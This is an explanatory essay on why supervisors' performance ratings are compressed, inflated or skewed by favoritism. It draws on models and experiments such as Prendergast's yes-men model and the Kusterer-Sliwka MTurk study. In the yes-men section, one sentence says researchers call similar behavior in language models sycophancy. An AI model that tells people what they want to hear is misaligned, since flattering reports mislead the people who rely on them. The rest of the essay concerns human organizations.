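### Is it a bias if it follows Bayes' rule?

Golman and Bhatia acknowledge that Alice's compression follows Bayes' rule, but still call it centrality bias. The name seems harsh from the employer's side. Employees who perform like a 60 have an average competence of 56.4, so Alice's estimates are right on average before the markup. If she reported performance as she saw it, her average squared error would rise from 23 to 36. Even stretching her estimates just enough to match the spread of true competence would raise the error to 25.6.

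Employees have more reason to complain. Those with a true competence of 60 get an average estimate of 56.4, however many of them Alice rates. Their estimates also depend on who else works there. Someone who performs like a 60 gets 56.4 where average competence is 50, but 63.6 where it is 70.

Sensible shrinking can also mislead an employer who combines ratings. Suppose three supervisors observe Barry independently and each reports a best estimate. Averaging their reports gives him only 64% of his lead, although their combined observations justify 84%. Each supervisor has allowed for luck that averaging would partly have removed.

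Centrality means that ratings vary less with performance than they should, and Bayes' rule determines how much they should vary. In the five-employee example, the accurate supervisor's ratings had a slope of 1 because anyone could see true performance. Where luck accounts for 36% of the variation, the right slope is 0.64, and only a lower slope suggests that the supervisor is reluctant to rate people differently. Few employers know how much of the variation comes from luck, so the bunched ratings at the Scandinavian firm could reflect reluctance, justified caution or both.

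### Dislike of inequality, and evaluators who pay the wage

Supervisors may also compress ratings because employees dislike being treated unequally. *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Inequality Aversion* (Grund and Przemeck, 2008; shorter version 2012) models a supervisor who cares about the well-being of subordinates with this dislike. The supervisor inflates ratings out of concern for the subordinates and compresses ratings because they dislike inequality. Such a supervisor might rate Ana and Emil closer together even when certain that they deserve a 30 and a 70.

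Researchers could test this account against the Bayesian one. Better information would spread out Alice's ratings, but it would not remove a supervisor's wish to keep colleagues equal. A supervisor with only one subordinate has no gap to narrow, but Alice would still shrink that person's rating as much as anyone else's.

All these supervisors pay employees with someone else's money. *Costs and benefits of discretion in performance evaluation and patterns of bias* (Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) models an evaluator who pays the employee's wage herself. She still compresses ratings, because she dislikes giving a rating far from the effort she expected. But each rating point costs her money, so she rates too low. She is lenient only if she can commit in advance to how she will distort the rating. Employees enjoy being overrated, so a credible promise of generous ratings lets her offer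 a lower fixed wage. She has to commit because she would otherwise break that promise once the work was done.

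## What does an evaluator gain by avoiding bad news?

Supervisors may also inflate ratings to save themselves trouble. Suppose Ana deserves a rating of 30. To give her that rating, the supervisor has to collect evidence that her work is poor, defend the rating when she challenges it, and sit through an unpleasant conversation. Afterward Ana may be less willing to help, and the supervisor's own boss may ask why the team has such a weak member. A rating of 60 avoids nearly all of this, and the owner pays for the raise that comes with it.

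In the model with a squared penalty, the trouble a supervisor expects from giving a low rating has the same effect as sympathy. A supervisor who expects each point withheld from Ana to bring more trouble gains by adding points, even without caring about her. High ratings alone therefore can't show whether a supervisor is being kind or self-protective.

### Gathering evidence and defending the rating

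Watching people work takes time that supervisors could spend on their own tasks, so ratings that look like justified caution may come from supervisors who didn't bother to look. In *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, Bol (2011) found that managers showed more centrality and more leniency where information was harder to gather. This fits both a manager who is saving effort and Alice. An employer could help Alice by giving her more information, but a manager who is saving effort might not read it.

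Even a well-informed supervisor may have to defend a low rating, while few employees ask for an explanation of a high one. Suppose the employer requires a meeting and a written justification for any rating below 50. Adding x points to a rating carries a penalty of 0.2 × x² for the supervisor, who would accept a penalty of up to 45 to avoid the meeting and the paperwork. The supervisor will therefore add up to 15 points. Ben deserves a 40 and gets exactly 50. Ana deserves a 30 and gets it, because adding 20 points would carry a penalty of 80. Everyone who deserves between 35 and 50 gets a 50, so readers of the ratings can't tell them apart. Requiring extra work for ratings below a particular grade therefore makes ratings bunch at that grade, though the worst work may still get a low rating.

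Having to justify ratings doesn't always push them up. Jawahar and Williams cite research suggesting that holding raters accountable may reduce leniency. The effect probably depends on who asks for the justification, since an employee will mostly question low ratings, but a supervisor's boss may question high ones too.

### The conversation

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they had no part in causing it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, students took a phone message asking another participant to call home, and the caller said the news was either good or bad. The students were more likely to pass on that the news was good than that it was bad, even though they had no reason to fear blame and no future relationship with the other person to protect.

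In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether reluctance to give bad news comes from private discomfort or from a wish to look sympathetic. Participants who had to tell someone the result of an intelligence test took longer to deliver a failing result than a passing one when the test taker could see them, but not when the test taker couldn't. This suggests that people hesitate partly because they want to look sympathetic. If so, a supervisor who has to tell Ana her rating in person would be more tempted to raise it than one who enters it in a confidential file.

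In a laboratory experiment by Daniel Ilgen and William Knowlton (1980), students acting as supervisors judged a subordinate privately and then chose what to say to the subordinate in person. Here too, the feedback to poor performers was kinder than the private judgment. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) cites this work for the view that managers can recognize poor performance well enough, but that it is hard to get them to report it. The students' private judgments support that view, but the students had just watched the subordinate work. A manager who sees an employee once a month may have trouble both recognizing poor performance and reporting it.

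Some employers complain of the same thing in written answers included in the Association of Research Libraries' *Survey Results*. They describe supervisors who are uncomfortable with constructive feedback, let underperformers pass, or avoid negative feedback because they see it as confrontation. These answers show that employers recognize the problem, but not how often it changes a rating.

### How a low rating reflects on the evaluator

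A supervisor who hired Ana and then rates her at 30 admits a hiring mistake. In an experiment by Brandts (2015), managers gave overly favorable ratings to employees they had hired and overly harsh ratings to those they had explicitly decided against. A desire to protect their own judgment would explain both errors. But employees who had been assigned to the group externally showed the same biases, although they had no hiring decision to defend. They may have been copying the manager.

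An inaccurate rating can embarrass an evaluator too, since employees often have a good idea of how well they work. Kamphorst and Swank (2012), in *The Role of Performance Appraisals in Motivating Employees*, model managers who want their staff to work hard, only some of whom can judge performance. Employees work harder for a manager they trust to recognize good work. Employees who know their rating is wrong conclude that the manager can't judge them, and stop trying.

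Suppose 40% of employees are strong and the rest weak, every employee knows which they are, and half of managers can tell. Ability is 2 for strong employees and 1 for weak ones. Effort equals ability times the employee's trust in the manager, and output equals ability times effort. Suppose also that employees expect managers who can't tell to praise everyone. A strong employee who hears praise then has a trust of 0.5 and produces 0.5 × 2² = 2. A weak employee who hears praise knows it is wrong, so they have no trust in the manager and produce nothing. If a manager who can't tell praises everyone, average output is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If that manager instead criticizes everyone, the weak employees trust the manager fully, because they expect only competent managers to criticize, and each produces 1. The strong employees produce nothing, so average output is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The manager gets more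 output by praising everyone, although the praise is wrong 60% of the time.

In this version of the model, a manager who knows the truth has no reason to hide it. But Kamphorst and Swank show that when employees are unsure of their own ability, praise can raise effort by making them more confident, which gives managers a further reason to be positive.

High ratings can also reflect badly on a supervisor. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, by Grabner, Kunneke and Moers, studied a firm where a committee reviewed supervisors' ratings. Supervisors who inflated ratings received lower ratings themselves, and those who compressed their ratings less were more likely to be promoted. At the Scandinavian firm, by contrast, generous raters got better ratings from their own bosses. The effect of leniency on a supervisor's reputation depends on whether the firm sees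 high ratings as a sign of a good team or a soft manager.

### Managers who admit it

Some managers admit that they distort ratings. Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia interviewed 60 executives at seven large organizations for *Behind the Mask* (1987). The executives said accuracy was only one of their aims, and often not the main one. They inflated ratings to get an employee a bigger raise, to avoid a confrontation, or to keep a damaging written record out of someone's file. Some did it to keep people outside the department from learning about its problems. A few said they had given an unwanted employee a high rating so that another department would take the person.

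They also lowered ratings deliberately, to shock someone into working harder, punish a rebellious subordinate, or build a case for dismissal. Evaluators sometimes want to deliver bad news, and a harsh rating can then serve them as well as a lenient one does.

The interviews are good evidence that some inflated ratings are deliberate, but they don't show how many. Executives may prefer to describe a careless rating as a shrewd one, and people who distort ratings to protect themselves may say they did it for the employee. In *Delving into the Dark Side*, Gioia and Longenecker (1994) studied how executives themselves are appraised and called this the most politicized appraisal of all.

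### When the rating has consequences

If evaluators distort ratings to avoid trouble or to help employees, ratings should be higher when more depends on them. Jawahar and Williams combined 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, that compared ratings used for raises, promotions and similar decisions with ratings used for research or employee development. Only about half of the individual studies had found the expected difference.

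Ratings that fed into decisions were on average 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings given for other purposes, which puts the average one above about 60% of the ratings in the other group. Measurement error widens the spread of ratings, so a difference looks smaller when expressed in standard deviations. To correct for this, Jawahar and Williams divided by the square root of an assumed reliability of 0.60 and reported an effect of 0.32.

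The effect varied a great deal between studies. Jawahar and Williams's estimate of its range runs from −0.46 to 1.11, so if true effects follow a bell curve, ratings for decisions would be the lower ones in about a fifth of settings. The corrected effect was larger where the evaluator had more to lose:

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Field: 0.41 | Laboratory: 0.09 |
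| Raters | People in organizations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 |
| Direction | Supervisors rating subordinates: 0.40 | Subordinates rating supervisors: 0.09 |

Each comparison is based on few studies, and only six of the 22 were done in a laboratory. The three comparisons may also partly overlap, because practicing managers are more likely to take part in field studies.

The pattern is equally consistent with self-protection and sympathy. Ratings for research are usually confidential and don't affect anyone's pay, so a manager who gives one avoids a difficult conversation with the employee and any retaliation, but also can't use the rating to do the employee a favor. To separate these motives, researchers need a setting in which the evaluator can help the worker but has nothing to fear from them.

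### Strangers rating strangers

Kusterer and Sliwka's transcription experiment comes close to this. In November 2019, 780 people on Amazon MTurk, a website for small jobs, each transcribed ten pages of ten images, with 17 to 25 seconds per page. Their performance was the percentage of images they transcribed correctly. Another 780 people then acted as supervisors, each rating one randomly assigned worker from 0 to 100.

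The raters had tried two pages of the task themselves, and they saw a chart of all the workers' scores. Each rater then saw how their own worker had done on either one or four randomly selected pages. The matching was anonymous, so no rater had to face the worker, and none had hired the worker or expected to work with them again.

All raters earned $4 plus 1 cent for each image their worker had typed correctly. Under accuracy pay, the researchers deducted 0.04 cents times the squared rating error, so that an error of 10 points cost the rater 4 cents and an error of 50 points cost $1. All workers earned $1, and in the bonus conditions they earned another 2 cents per rating point. The researchers paid this bonus, so a rater without accuracy pay could be generous for free. There were 130 pairs in each of six conditions:

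| Worker's bonus depends on rating | Accuracy pay for rater | Pages seen | Mean performance | Mean rating | Variance of ratings | Variation in performance that ratings predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 638 | 18.0% |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 427 | 12.0% |
| Yes | No | 1 | 42.8 | 51.5 | 633 | 7.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 46.7 | 551 | 13.4% |
| Yes | No | 4 | 42.7 | 50.4 | 562 | 16.8% |
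| Yes | Yes | 4 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 445 | 26.4% |

When nothing depended on the ratings, they were about right on average, which suggests that raters gave little weight to the pleasure a worker might take in a high rating. When the rating set the worker's bonus, the average rose by 8.3 points. The slope of ratings against the page the rater had seen did not measurably change, so the bonus raised the constant in the rating equation.

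That increase is about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings. The field studies in Jawahar and Williams's analysis show nearly the same effect, 0.32, without the correction for unreliability. Sympathy for a stranger can therefore produce about as much leniency as researchers have found in real organizations, without any fear of the employee. Fear may still play a part in those organizations, since managers may also have stronger reasons to be accurate than people on MTurk do.

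Accuracy pay removed about two-thirds of the leniency that the bonus had caused, after adjustment for what the raters had seen. The remaining effect of the bonus, about 3 points, was not statistically significant. Under accuracy pay, ratings in the one-page bonus condition were still 4.2 points above performance. A rater who cared only about their own money and the worker's would add 4.2 points if they valued a dollar for the worker at about 17 cents of their own. Raters who also cared about accuracy for its own sake must have valued the worker's dollar more highly.

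Seeing four pages made raters distinguish more between good and bad work. For each extra point of performance they saw, ratings rose by 0.72 points instead of 0.49. The average rating barely fell, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so better information might still reduce leniency somewhat.

The last column of the table suggests that bonuses make ratings less informative and more pages make them more informative, but with 130 pairs per condition, these percentages are rough. When there is no bonus, accuracy pay seems to lower the figure from 18% to 12%, which makes little sense in the model and may well be chance. Kusterer and Sliwka also calculated what an employer would earn by using the ratings to decide whom to promote. When workers received a bonus, accuracy pay raised the employer's profit by a statistically significant 1.2 points, on a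 base of about 46. Evidence that the bonus itself lowered the profit was weaker.

### Compressed ratings that vary too much

Ratings varied more than performance did in all six conditions, but when nothing was at stake, they rose by only 0.60 points for each point of performance on the page the rater saw.

Both can be true because most of the variation in ratings came from differences among the raters rather than from the performance they saw. The results imply that performance on a single page had a variance of about 500, twice that of performance over all ten pages. With a slope of 0.60, this accounts for 0.60² × 500, or 180, of the variance of 638 in ratings. The other 458 came from the raters. Two people who each see 5 correct answers out of 10 might give a 45 and an 80, because they differ in generosity, in how far they trust a single page, or in how carefully they read the instructions.

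Each worker in the experiment had a different rater, so differences between raters widened the spread of ratings. In an office where one supervisor rates the whole team, a generous supervisor raises everyone's ratings together, and the spread within the team stays narrow. The same rating habits could therefore produce widely scattered ratings on MTurk and tightly bunched ratings in a firm.

The spread of ratings can shrink as the ratings improve. With four pages instead of one, ratings followed performance more closely, but their variance fell from 633 to 562 without accuracy pay and from 551 to 445 with it. In *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, an earlier version of the study, Kusterer and Sliwka (2022) suggest that better information reduced the raters' mistakes. Several field studies, including Bol's, use the variance of ratings to measure how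 well supervisors distinguish between employees, and Kusterer and Sliwka warn against this.

### Kind raters took more care

Kusterer and Sliwka expected the kindest raters to inflate ratings most when a bonus was at stake, but they did not find this. They measured kindness by having raters divide money between themselves and a worker they had not rated. Without a bonus or accuracy pay, raters one standard deviation kinder than average gave ratings 5.6 points higher. With a bonus, the difference was only about 2 points, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that it shrank. Inflating a rating cost raters money only if they had accuracy pay, so even slightly kind people may have been willing to inflate.

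Kinder raters also put more effort into the rating. Those who tested as prosocial spent 28% more time on it than those who tested as individualistic. Kinder raters also wrote longer explanations and had a smaller average squared error. Kusterer and Sliwka had not designed the experiment to explain this greater accuracy, but raters who wrote more were also more accurate, which suggests that care was part of the reason.

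An evaluator who doesn't care about employees has less reason to do Ana a favor, but also less reason to find out how well she works. In this experiment, the information was already on the screen, but some raters still didn't make the effort to use it.

### When the evaluator and the employee have to keep working together

The experiment can't show how much leniency comes from fear of spoiling a working relationship, because the raters on MTurk could leave without learning how the worker felt about the rating. A supervisor has to keep working with the employee and may need their help with an urgent order the next day. The experiment's final stage does show that workers react to ratings.

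After learning their rating and their true performance, 764 of the workers divided money between themselves and their rater. Those rated below their performance gave up 23 cents on average, which brought the rater 42 cents. Those rated above it gave up 33 cents, which brought the rater 59 cents. Workers rewarded high ratings even when their pay hadn't depended on the rating. They knew their true scores, so the difference doesn't just reflect anger at having done badly. The raters didn't have to take these reactions into account when they chose their ratings, so fear of them can't explain the leniency in the experiment.

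An evaluator in a firm can anticipate such reactions. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied an online retailer where some pairs of employees rated each other at the same time. These mutual ratings were higher on average than one-sided ones. Either fear of a low rating in return or an unspoken exchange of favors would explain this. But pairs were more likely to rate each other if they were demographically similar, worked close together in the organization, or had strong incentives to cooperate. Such colleagues may like each other more or work better together, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reciprocity.

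The managers Bol studied gave more lenient and more compressed ratings when they had strong relationships with their employees. A manager who is close to the whole team has more to lose from each low rating, and may want to avoid ranking its members at all. Affection would produce much the same leniency, and field data on relationships can't easily separate it from fear of the consequences.

Kusterer and Sliwka suggest that the best evaluator may be kind to people in general but not close to the person being rated. But a distant evaluator usually knows less about the work. A colleague at the next desk knows how Ana handles a difficult client, but has a reason to rate her leniently because they will still sit together after the ratings come out.

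## When do evaluators favor people they like, and how do subordinates exploit it?

A supervisor's sympathy for employees in general raises everyone's rating, but special fondness for one employee raises that person's rating above the others'. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) cites an online survey of 302 senior executives at large US companies, in which 84% said that favoritism existed in their company and 23% admitted to practicing it themselves.

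### The price of a favor

In Prendergast and Topel's model, a favor follows the same formula as the leniency markup, with liking for one employee in place of concern for all of them:

favor = liking × pay per rating point ÷ penalty weight

The penalty weight is how heavily the firm fines the supervisor for reports that differ from the firm's own observation. Suppose each rating point brings the employee $10 and the penalty weight is 0.4. Ben's 25 extra points then bring him $250 and imply that the supervisor values a dollar for Ben as much as a dollar of their own. If the firm halves the pay per point, the supervisor adds only 12.5 points. Ben then gains $62.50, a quarter as much, because he gets half as many extra points and each is worth half as much.

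Favoritism hurts the firm because employees don't know in advance whether their supervisor will like them, and they want higher pay for taking that risk. It also makes the firm worse at assigning people to jobs. Suppose the firm keeps people with above-average ratings in technical jobs and moves the rest to administrative ones, and that anyone who is good at one kind of work is equally bad at the other. With Alice's numbers, where talent has a standard deviation of 8 and luck one of 6, a firm that relies on ratings alone puts about 20% of people in the wrong job even if supervisors have no favorites. If favors and grudges have a standard deviation of 5 points, the figure rises to 28%. Halving the pay per point reduces that standard deviation to 2.5 points and the share of people in the wrong job to 23%.

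### Flatter pay and rigid rules

A firm can therefore get better information from supervisors by making pay depend less on it. If employees don't mind risk, Prendergast and Topel find that the firm should base pay entirely on its own observation, however rough, and use the supervisor's report only to assign jobs. Job assignments don't affect pay in the model, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. Real firms would find this separation harder because promotions usually bring a raise, so a supervisor could still do Ben a favor by recommending him for a promotion.

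The same reasoning may explain some bureaucratic rules. Favoritism, unlike ordinary measurement error, grows with the weight that the supervisor's report carries. A firm therefore gives the report less weight than its accuracy alone would justify, and gives more to things the supervisor can't change, such as seniority. It has to keep to this rule even when the ratings look reliable, because supervisors who expected it to make exceptions would go back to doing favors.

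Prendergast and Topel mention an economics department that grants tenure to anyone with six articles in refereed journals, including one in a top-five journal, and pays little attention to what senior colleagues think of the research. They also cite a finding from 1984 that only 14% of nonunion firms ignored seniority and based layoffs on productivity alone. Firms may have other reasons to protect long-serving staff, though, so this figure is weak evidence of how many fear favoritism. *Favoritism in the Federal Workplace*, a study of US government employees, rejects formal constraints as a remedy and recommends more transparency instead.

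### When favoritism costs the firm little

Supervisors enjoy being able to reward people they like. In the model, they accept a lower salary for a job with this power, so a firm can profit from granting it.

In the following example, liking averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.2. When favoritism makes pay vary with a standard deviation of $100, employees want an extra $10 to accept it, and this compensation grows with the square of the standard deviation. The table leaves out the penalties, which only move money from the supervisor to the firm.

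| Pay per rating point | Penalty weight | Standard deviation of favors, in points | Value of the power to the supervisor | Compensation for employee's risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.4 | 5 | $10 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| $10 | 0.2 | 10 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | 0.1 | 20 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| $5 | 0.05 | 20 | $20 | $10 | $10 |

When pay is $10 a point, the best penalty weight is 0.2. At $5 a point, the firm can do equally well, but no better, by lowering the weight to 0.05. Flatter pay has no advantage, so the firm sets pay as though favoritism didn't exist. When job assignments matter too, the firm raises the penalty. Prendergast and Topel show that it then makes pay depend more on supervisors' reports than it would without favoritism.

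All this requires the firm to set the right penalty, which may be impossible. If the firm observes work poorly, a heavy penalty punishes supervisors for the firm's mistakes. Supervisors who dislike risk would want higher salaries in return, so the firm may settle for a light penalty and flatter pay. The penalty also motivates supervisors to watch people's work carefully, and the size that best controls favors may lead them to watch too much or too little.

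In Prendergast and Topel's model, employees who face a prejudiced supervisor suffer no harm on average, because their pay compensates them. This assumes they can foresee the prejudice and hold out for more money. Someone with no other job offer may have to accept the prejudice for the same pay as everyone else.

### Good work also makes people likable

If Emil's supervisor likes him and rates him highly, the liking may have caused the rating, or his work may have caused both. An employee who rescues a failing project becomes popular and also deserves a high rating. Well-liked employees would therefore get better ratings even from supervisors who showed no favoritism.

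One way to separate the two explanations is to compare employees with the same measured performance. Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, did this at a call center that had several fairly objective performance measures as well as supervisors' ratings. They expected supervisors to be closer to their employees in small teams. Among employees with equal measured performance, they found strong evidence that ratings were higher in smaller teams, and some evidence that ratings were higher when the supervisor had rated the employee before.

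Supervisors of small teams probably also know more about each person's work, but better knowledge alone should lower some ratings as well as raise others. A more serious concern is that people in small teams may do better work in ways the measures don't capture, such as calming an angry caller. Employees who stay long enough to get a second rating may also be better than those who leave.

*Are Referrals More Productive or More Likeable?* (Shwed and Kalev, 2013) examines a global information technology firm that scored its sales staff in three ways, ranging from a measure close to actual productivity to a highly subjective one. Employees who had known someone at the firm before joining had an advantage in the evaluations that was unrelated to their concrete performance. Shwed and Kalev point out that this contact need not be the rater, since a manager may hear flattering stories about the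 newcomer from colleagues.

Some firms make supervisors fit their ratings to a fixed distribution, so they cannot rate everyone generously. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study of such a system. Employees got higher ratings the longer they had worked with their supervisor, and lower ratings the larger the age gap between them. The ratings still predicted later performance and promotions, so favoritism may have distorted them without making them useless. Long-serving employees may also have earned part of their advantage.

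### Friends on a fruit farm

Comparisons at equal performance have a further weakness, because a manager can help friends perform better. *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) studied this at a British fruit farm during the 2003 season. The workers and managers were students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on the farm. The study covered 144 workers and 10 managers, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials.

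The workers earned a fixed amount for each kilogram they picked, so nobody had to rate them. But each manager oversaw about 20 workers and could make their work easier or harder. The manager decided who picked which row, and some rows had more fruit than others. Managers also had to bring empty crates to replace full ones. A worker who waits five minutes in every hour for a crate loses about 8% of the day's output.

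Bandiera and colleagues treated a worker and a manager as connected if they shared a nationality, lived near each other on the farm or had arrived at about the same time. A senior employee reassigned people to fields every day according to how much fruit was ripe, so the same worker had a connected manager on some days and not on others. Comparing the same worker across both kinds of days rules out the explanation that good pickers make more friends.

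While managers earned a fixed wage, a worker picked 9% more on days with a connected manager, and so earned 9% more. The researchers then had the farm add a bonus for managers that rose with the average productivity of the workers in their field. After that, connections made no difference, and managers gave their attention to the most able workers. Less able workers picked less under a connected manager than before the bonus.

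The 9% advantage disappeared when managers had a bonus, which suggests that they had been doing favors. If they had instead known better how to motivate people from their own country, a bonus would have given them even more reason to use that knowledge. The favors harmed other workers. Connected workers gained most when few others in the field were also connected, and average productivity on the farm fell as connections increased, as long as managers had fixed pay.

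The favored workers did pick more fruit. If their managers had also rated them, high ratings would have matched the weight of fruit picked, and a comparison like the one at the call center would have shown no bias.

Berger, Herbertz and Sliwka (2011), in *Managerial Incentives and Favoritism in Promotion Decisions*, found a similar pattern in survey data from many firms. Employees had a higher opinion of promotion decisions in firms where managers had performance-related pay. This is weaker evidence than the farm experiment, because firms that pay managers this way may be better run in other ways.

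### Smoking breaks and promotions

Managers' social contacts may affect promotions too. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2023), in *The Old Boys' Club*, used records and surveys from a large financial institution that rotated its managers between teams. Employees got their next manager almost at random, so an employee's own work is unlikely to explain which manager they got.

At one firm, men who moved from a female to a male manager reached higher pay grades than men who moved from one female manager to another. Men who lost a male manager fell behind by a similar amount, while women did equally well under either, as a chart from the American Economic Association shows. An earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Old Boys' Club* (2019), reports that differences in effort or output could not explain the men's advantage. That advantage was large enough to account for about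 a third of the firm's gender gap in promotions.

Cullen and Perez-Truglia also looked at smokers to test whether socializing was responsible. When men who smoked moved to a male manager who also smoked, they took more breaks with him, and the firm later promoted them at a higher rate, again without any difference in effort or performance. The advantage of having a male manager appeared only among men who worked close to their manager. If managers had simply thought more highly of men, distance should have mattered less.

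Contact may still have helped employees by informing managers rather than by winning their affection. A manager who chats with someone every day learns more about that person's talents and has less reason to rate them near the average. That alone can lead to more promotions, as it may have at the Japanese manufacturer. In that case, the promoted smokers would have deserved their promotions, but managers would have overlooked equally talented colleagues who stayed at their desks. Researchers could check this by comparing how well promoted employees from each group did in their new jobs.

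### Agreeing with the manager

A laboratory experiment can rule out the possibility that a manager and a worker are close because the worker performs well. Robin and colleagues first asked participants for their opinions on four topics, some about art and some about policy. Three workers then did a task, and a manager decided which of them would receive a higher payment. The manager could look at both performance and opinions. In the basic version, workers had stated their opinions before they knew the manager's, so any agreement was accidental.

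Most managers rewarded the best performer, but agreeing with the manager's opinions also helped, especially on much-debated topics. In another version, workers learned the manager's opinions and could revise their own before the manager saw them, and most did. Some people like to conform for its own sake, so in a further version chance decided the payment. Workers changed their opinions less in that version, which shows that most of the conformity was an attempt to win the money. Those who had done badly at the task changed their opinions most.

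Managers who knew that workers could fake agreement gave it less weight but still rewarded it. When a manager's own pay depended on the workers' output, performance counted for more, but agreement still helped and workers conformed as much as before. A bonus for managers therefore reduced favoritism here, whereas on the farm it had ended it. Workers conformed less when they had to pay to change their opinion.

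Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, added this behavior to Prendergast and Topel's model. Their manager likes a worker more the closer the worker's stated opinion is to the manager's own, while the worker finds it unpleasant to misstate an opinion. The best statement lies between the two true opinions, and the pull toward the manager's is

pull = (pay per rating point)² ÷ penalty weight

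Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, the worker's is 0.2, the manager's is 0.8, and the strength of the worker's attachment to the truth is 2. If the pull toward the manager's opinion is also 2, the worker states an opinion of 0.5. Doubling the pay per rating point raises the pull to 8 and the stated opinion to 0.68.

In their model, workers who pretend also work less hard. This result depends on the assumption that pretending and working each make the other more tiring. If the two burdens simply added up, pretending would not reduce effort in the model.

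### How an honest boss gets yes-men

Subordinates may tell supervisors what they want to hear even when the supervisor wants the truth and has no favorites. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that the way firms motivate people to gather information can cause this. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, describes the setup. A boss wants to know some number and asks an employee to investigate. The boss can't see how hard the employee works, and nobody will ever learn the true number, so the only way to reward good research is to pay more when the employee's report is close to the boss's own rough idea of the answer.

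Suppose Dev has to estimate sales of a new product, in thousands of units. His research gives an estimate of 60, with a typical error of 6, and the boss has a private hunch with a typical error of 8. If Dev knows nothing about the hunch, his best guess is that it is also near 60, so he reports 60. The reward works as intended, because more careful research brings him closer to the hunch on average.

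Now suppose Dev overhears a hint that the boss expects 40, and such hints have a typical error of 10. His research also predicts the boss's hunch with a typical error of √(6² + 8²) = 10. The two predictions are equally reliable, so his best guess is halfway between them, and he reports 50.

The boss can't fully undo this, because even a boss who knows exactly how Dev combines his research with hints doesn't know what Dev overheard. After the best possible correction, the error in the sales estimate from Dev's report is about 11.7 instead of 6, so the estimate is less accurate than the boss's own hunch. If hints had a typical error of only 5, Dev would give them 80% of the weight, and the error after correction would be about 21. If he knew the hunch exactly, he would repeat it, and the boss would learn nothing.

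Stronger incentives distort Dev's report more if he also dislikes misreporting his research. Suppose his discomfort grows with the square of the distance between his report and his finding, and his reward falls at the same rate with the square of the distance between his report and the boss's hunch. He then reports 55, halfway between his finding of 60 and his best guess of the hunch, 50. If the boss triples the reward, he reports 52.5. Without any reward he would report 60, but he would have no reason to do the research. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to keep its employees honest by giving up incentive pay, and that yes-men are likely to make its decisions more centralized.

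Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get employees both to work and to tell the truth. In Dev's case, the boss might ask him for two numbers, his own finding and his prediction of the boss's hunch, and pay him only for the accuracy of the prediction. Dev would then have a reason to do the research and no reason to misstate his finding. But he would also have to trust the boss not to hold an unwelcome finding against him in his next rating.

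In Prendergast's model, the boss should keep their hunch secret for as long as possible, but a post on Overcoming Bias objects that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors may judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Either motive would produce conformity even where the boss could check the facts, so the model probably explains only some yes-men. Researchers call similar behavior in language models sycophancy.

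Supervisors can become yes-men too. If a firm fines supervisors when their reports differ from its own observations, it discourages favoritism but also encourages them to report whatever management already believes. In the 1993 version of their paper, Prendergast and Topel gave this danger as one reason firms might use flatter pay and rigid rules instead of checking supervisors directly.

### When employees don't know who will rate them

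Economists use the term "influence activities" for effort that employees spend on pleasing or swaying an evaluator. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation Influence Activities and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues tested for such behavior in a large randomized experiment among local civil servants in China. Each employee had two supervisors, and only some employees knew which supervisor's evaluation would count.

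In an experiment by de Janvry and colleagues, civil servants who knew who would evaluate them tried to please that person, partly through real work. They shifted effort toward tasks that mattered more to the evaluator and that the evaluator could see. This earned them better assessments from that supervisor. Civil servants who were kept uncertain about the evaluator's identity did less to please the evaluator, and their work improved.

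Uncertainty about which supervisor will do the evaluation would help discourage employees from catering to one of them. Suppose an hour on one supervisor's pet project adds 3 points to the rating that supervisor would give and nothing to the other's, while an hour on work both value adds 2 points to either rating. An employee who knows that the first supervisor will be the evaluator will choose the pet project. If each supervisor is equally likely to be the evaluator, the pet project adds only 1.5 points on average, so the employee does better with the work both value, which still adds 2.

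Random assignment rules out the possibility that harder-working civil servants had ended up with evaluators who appreciated them. The experiment also measured a problem that comparing ratings with output could miss, since an evaluator's high marks for visible tasks may be accurate even while other work goes undone. But hiding the evaluator's identity helps only if the possible evaluators want different things. If both supervisors favored the same project, employees would work on it whoever did the rating. Hiding the evaluator is also impossible in a team with only one supervisor.

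## What do biased ratings cost, and which remedies work?

Inflated ratings make a firm pay for work it didn't get. Grabner and colleagues add that such ratings put people in the wrong jobs and keep weak employees from learning that they need to improve. Promoting a supervisor who inflates ratings makes the problem worse, because that person then rates more people in more important jobs. But ratings also affect how hard employees work, and leniency may make them work harder.

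Bol related managers' rating habits to their employees' later performance. Employees improved less where managers compressed ratings. Lenient ratings were followed by better performance, although standard economic models predict that biased ratings weaken incentives.

The rating equation helps explain the difference. Suppose each rating point brings Dev $10. Under an accurate supervisor, he earns $100 more for improving his performance by 10 points. Under a supervisor with a slope of 0.4, he earns only $40 more. If a supervisor adds 15 points to everyone's rating, Dev still earns the full $100 for the improvement. Leniency removes the reward for effort only if it lifts people over a pass mark, or to the top of the scale, whether they work or not.

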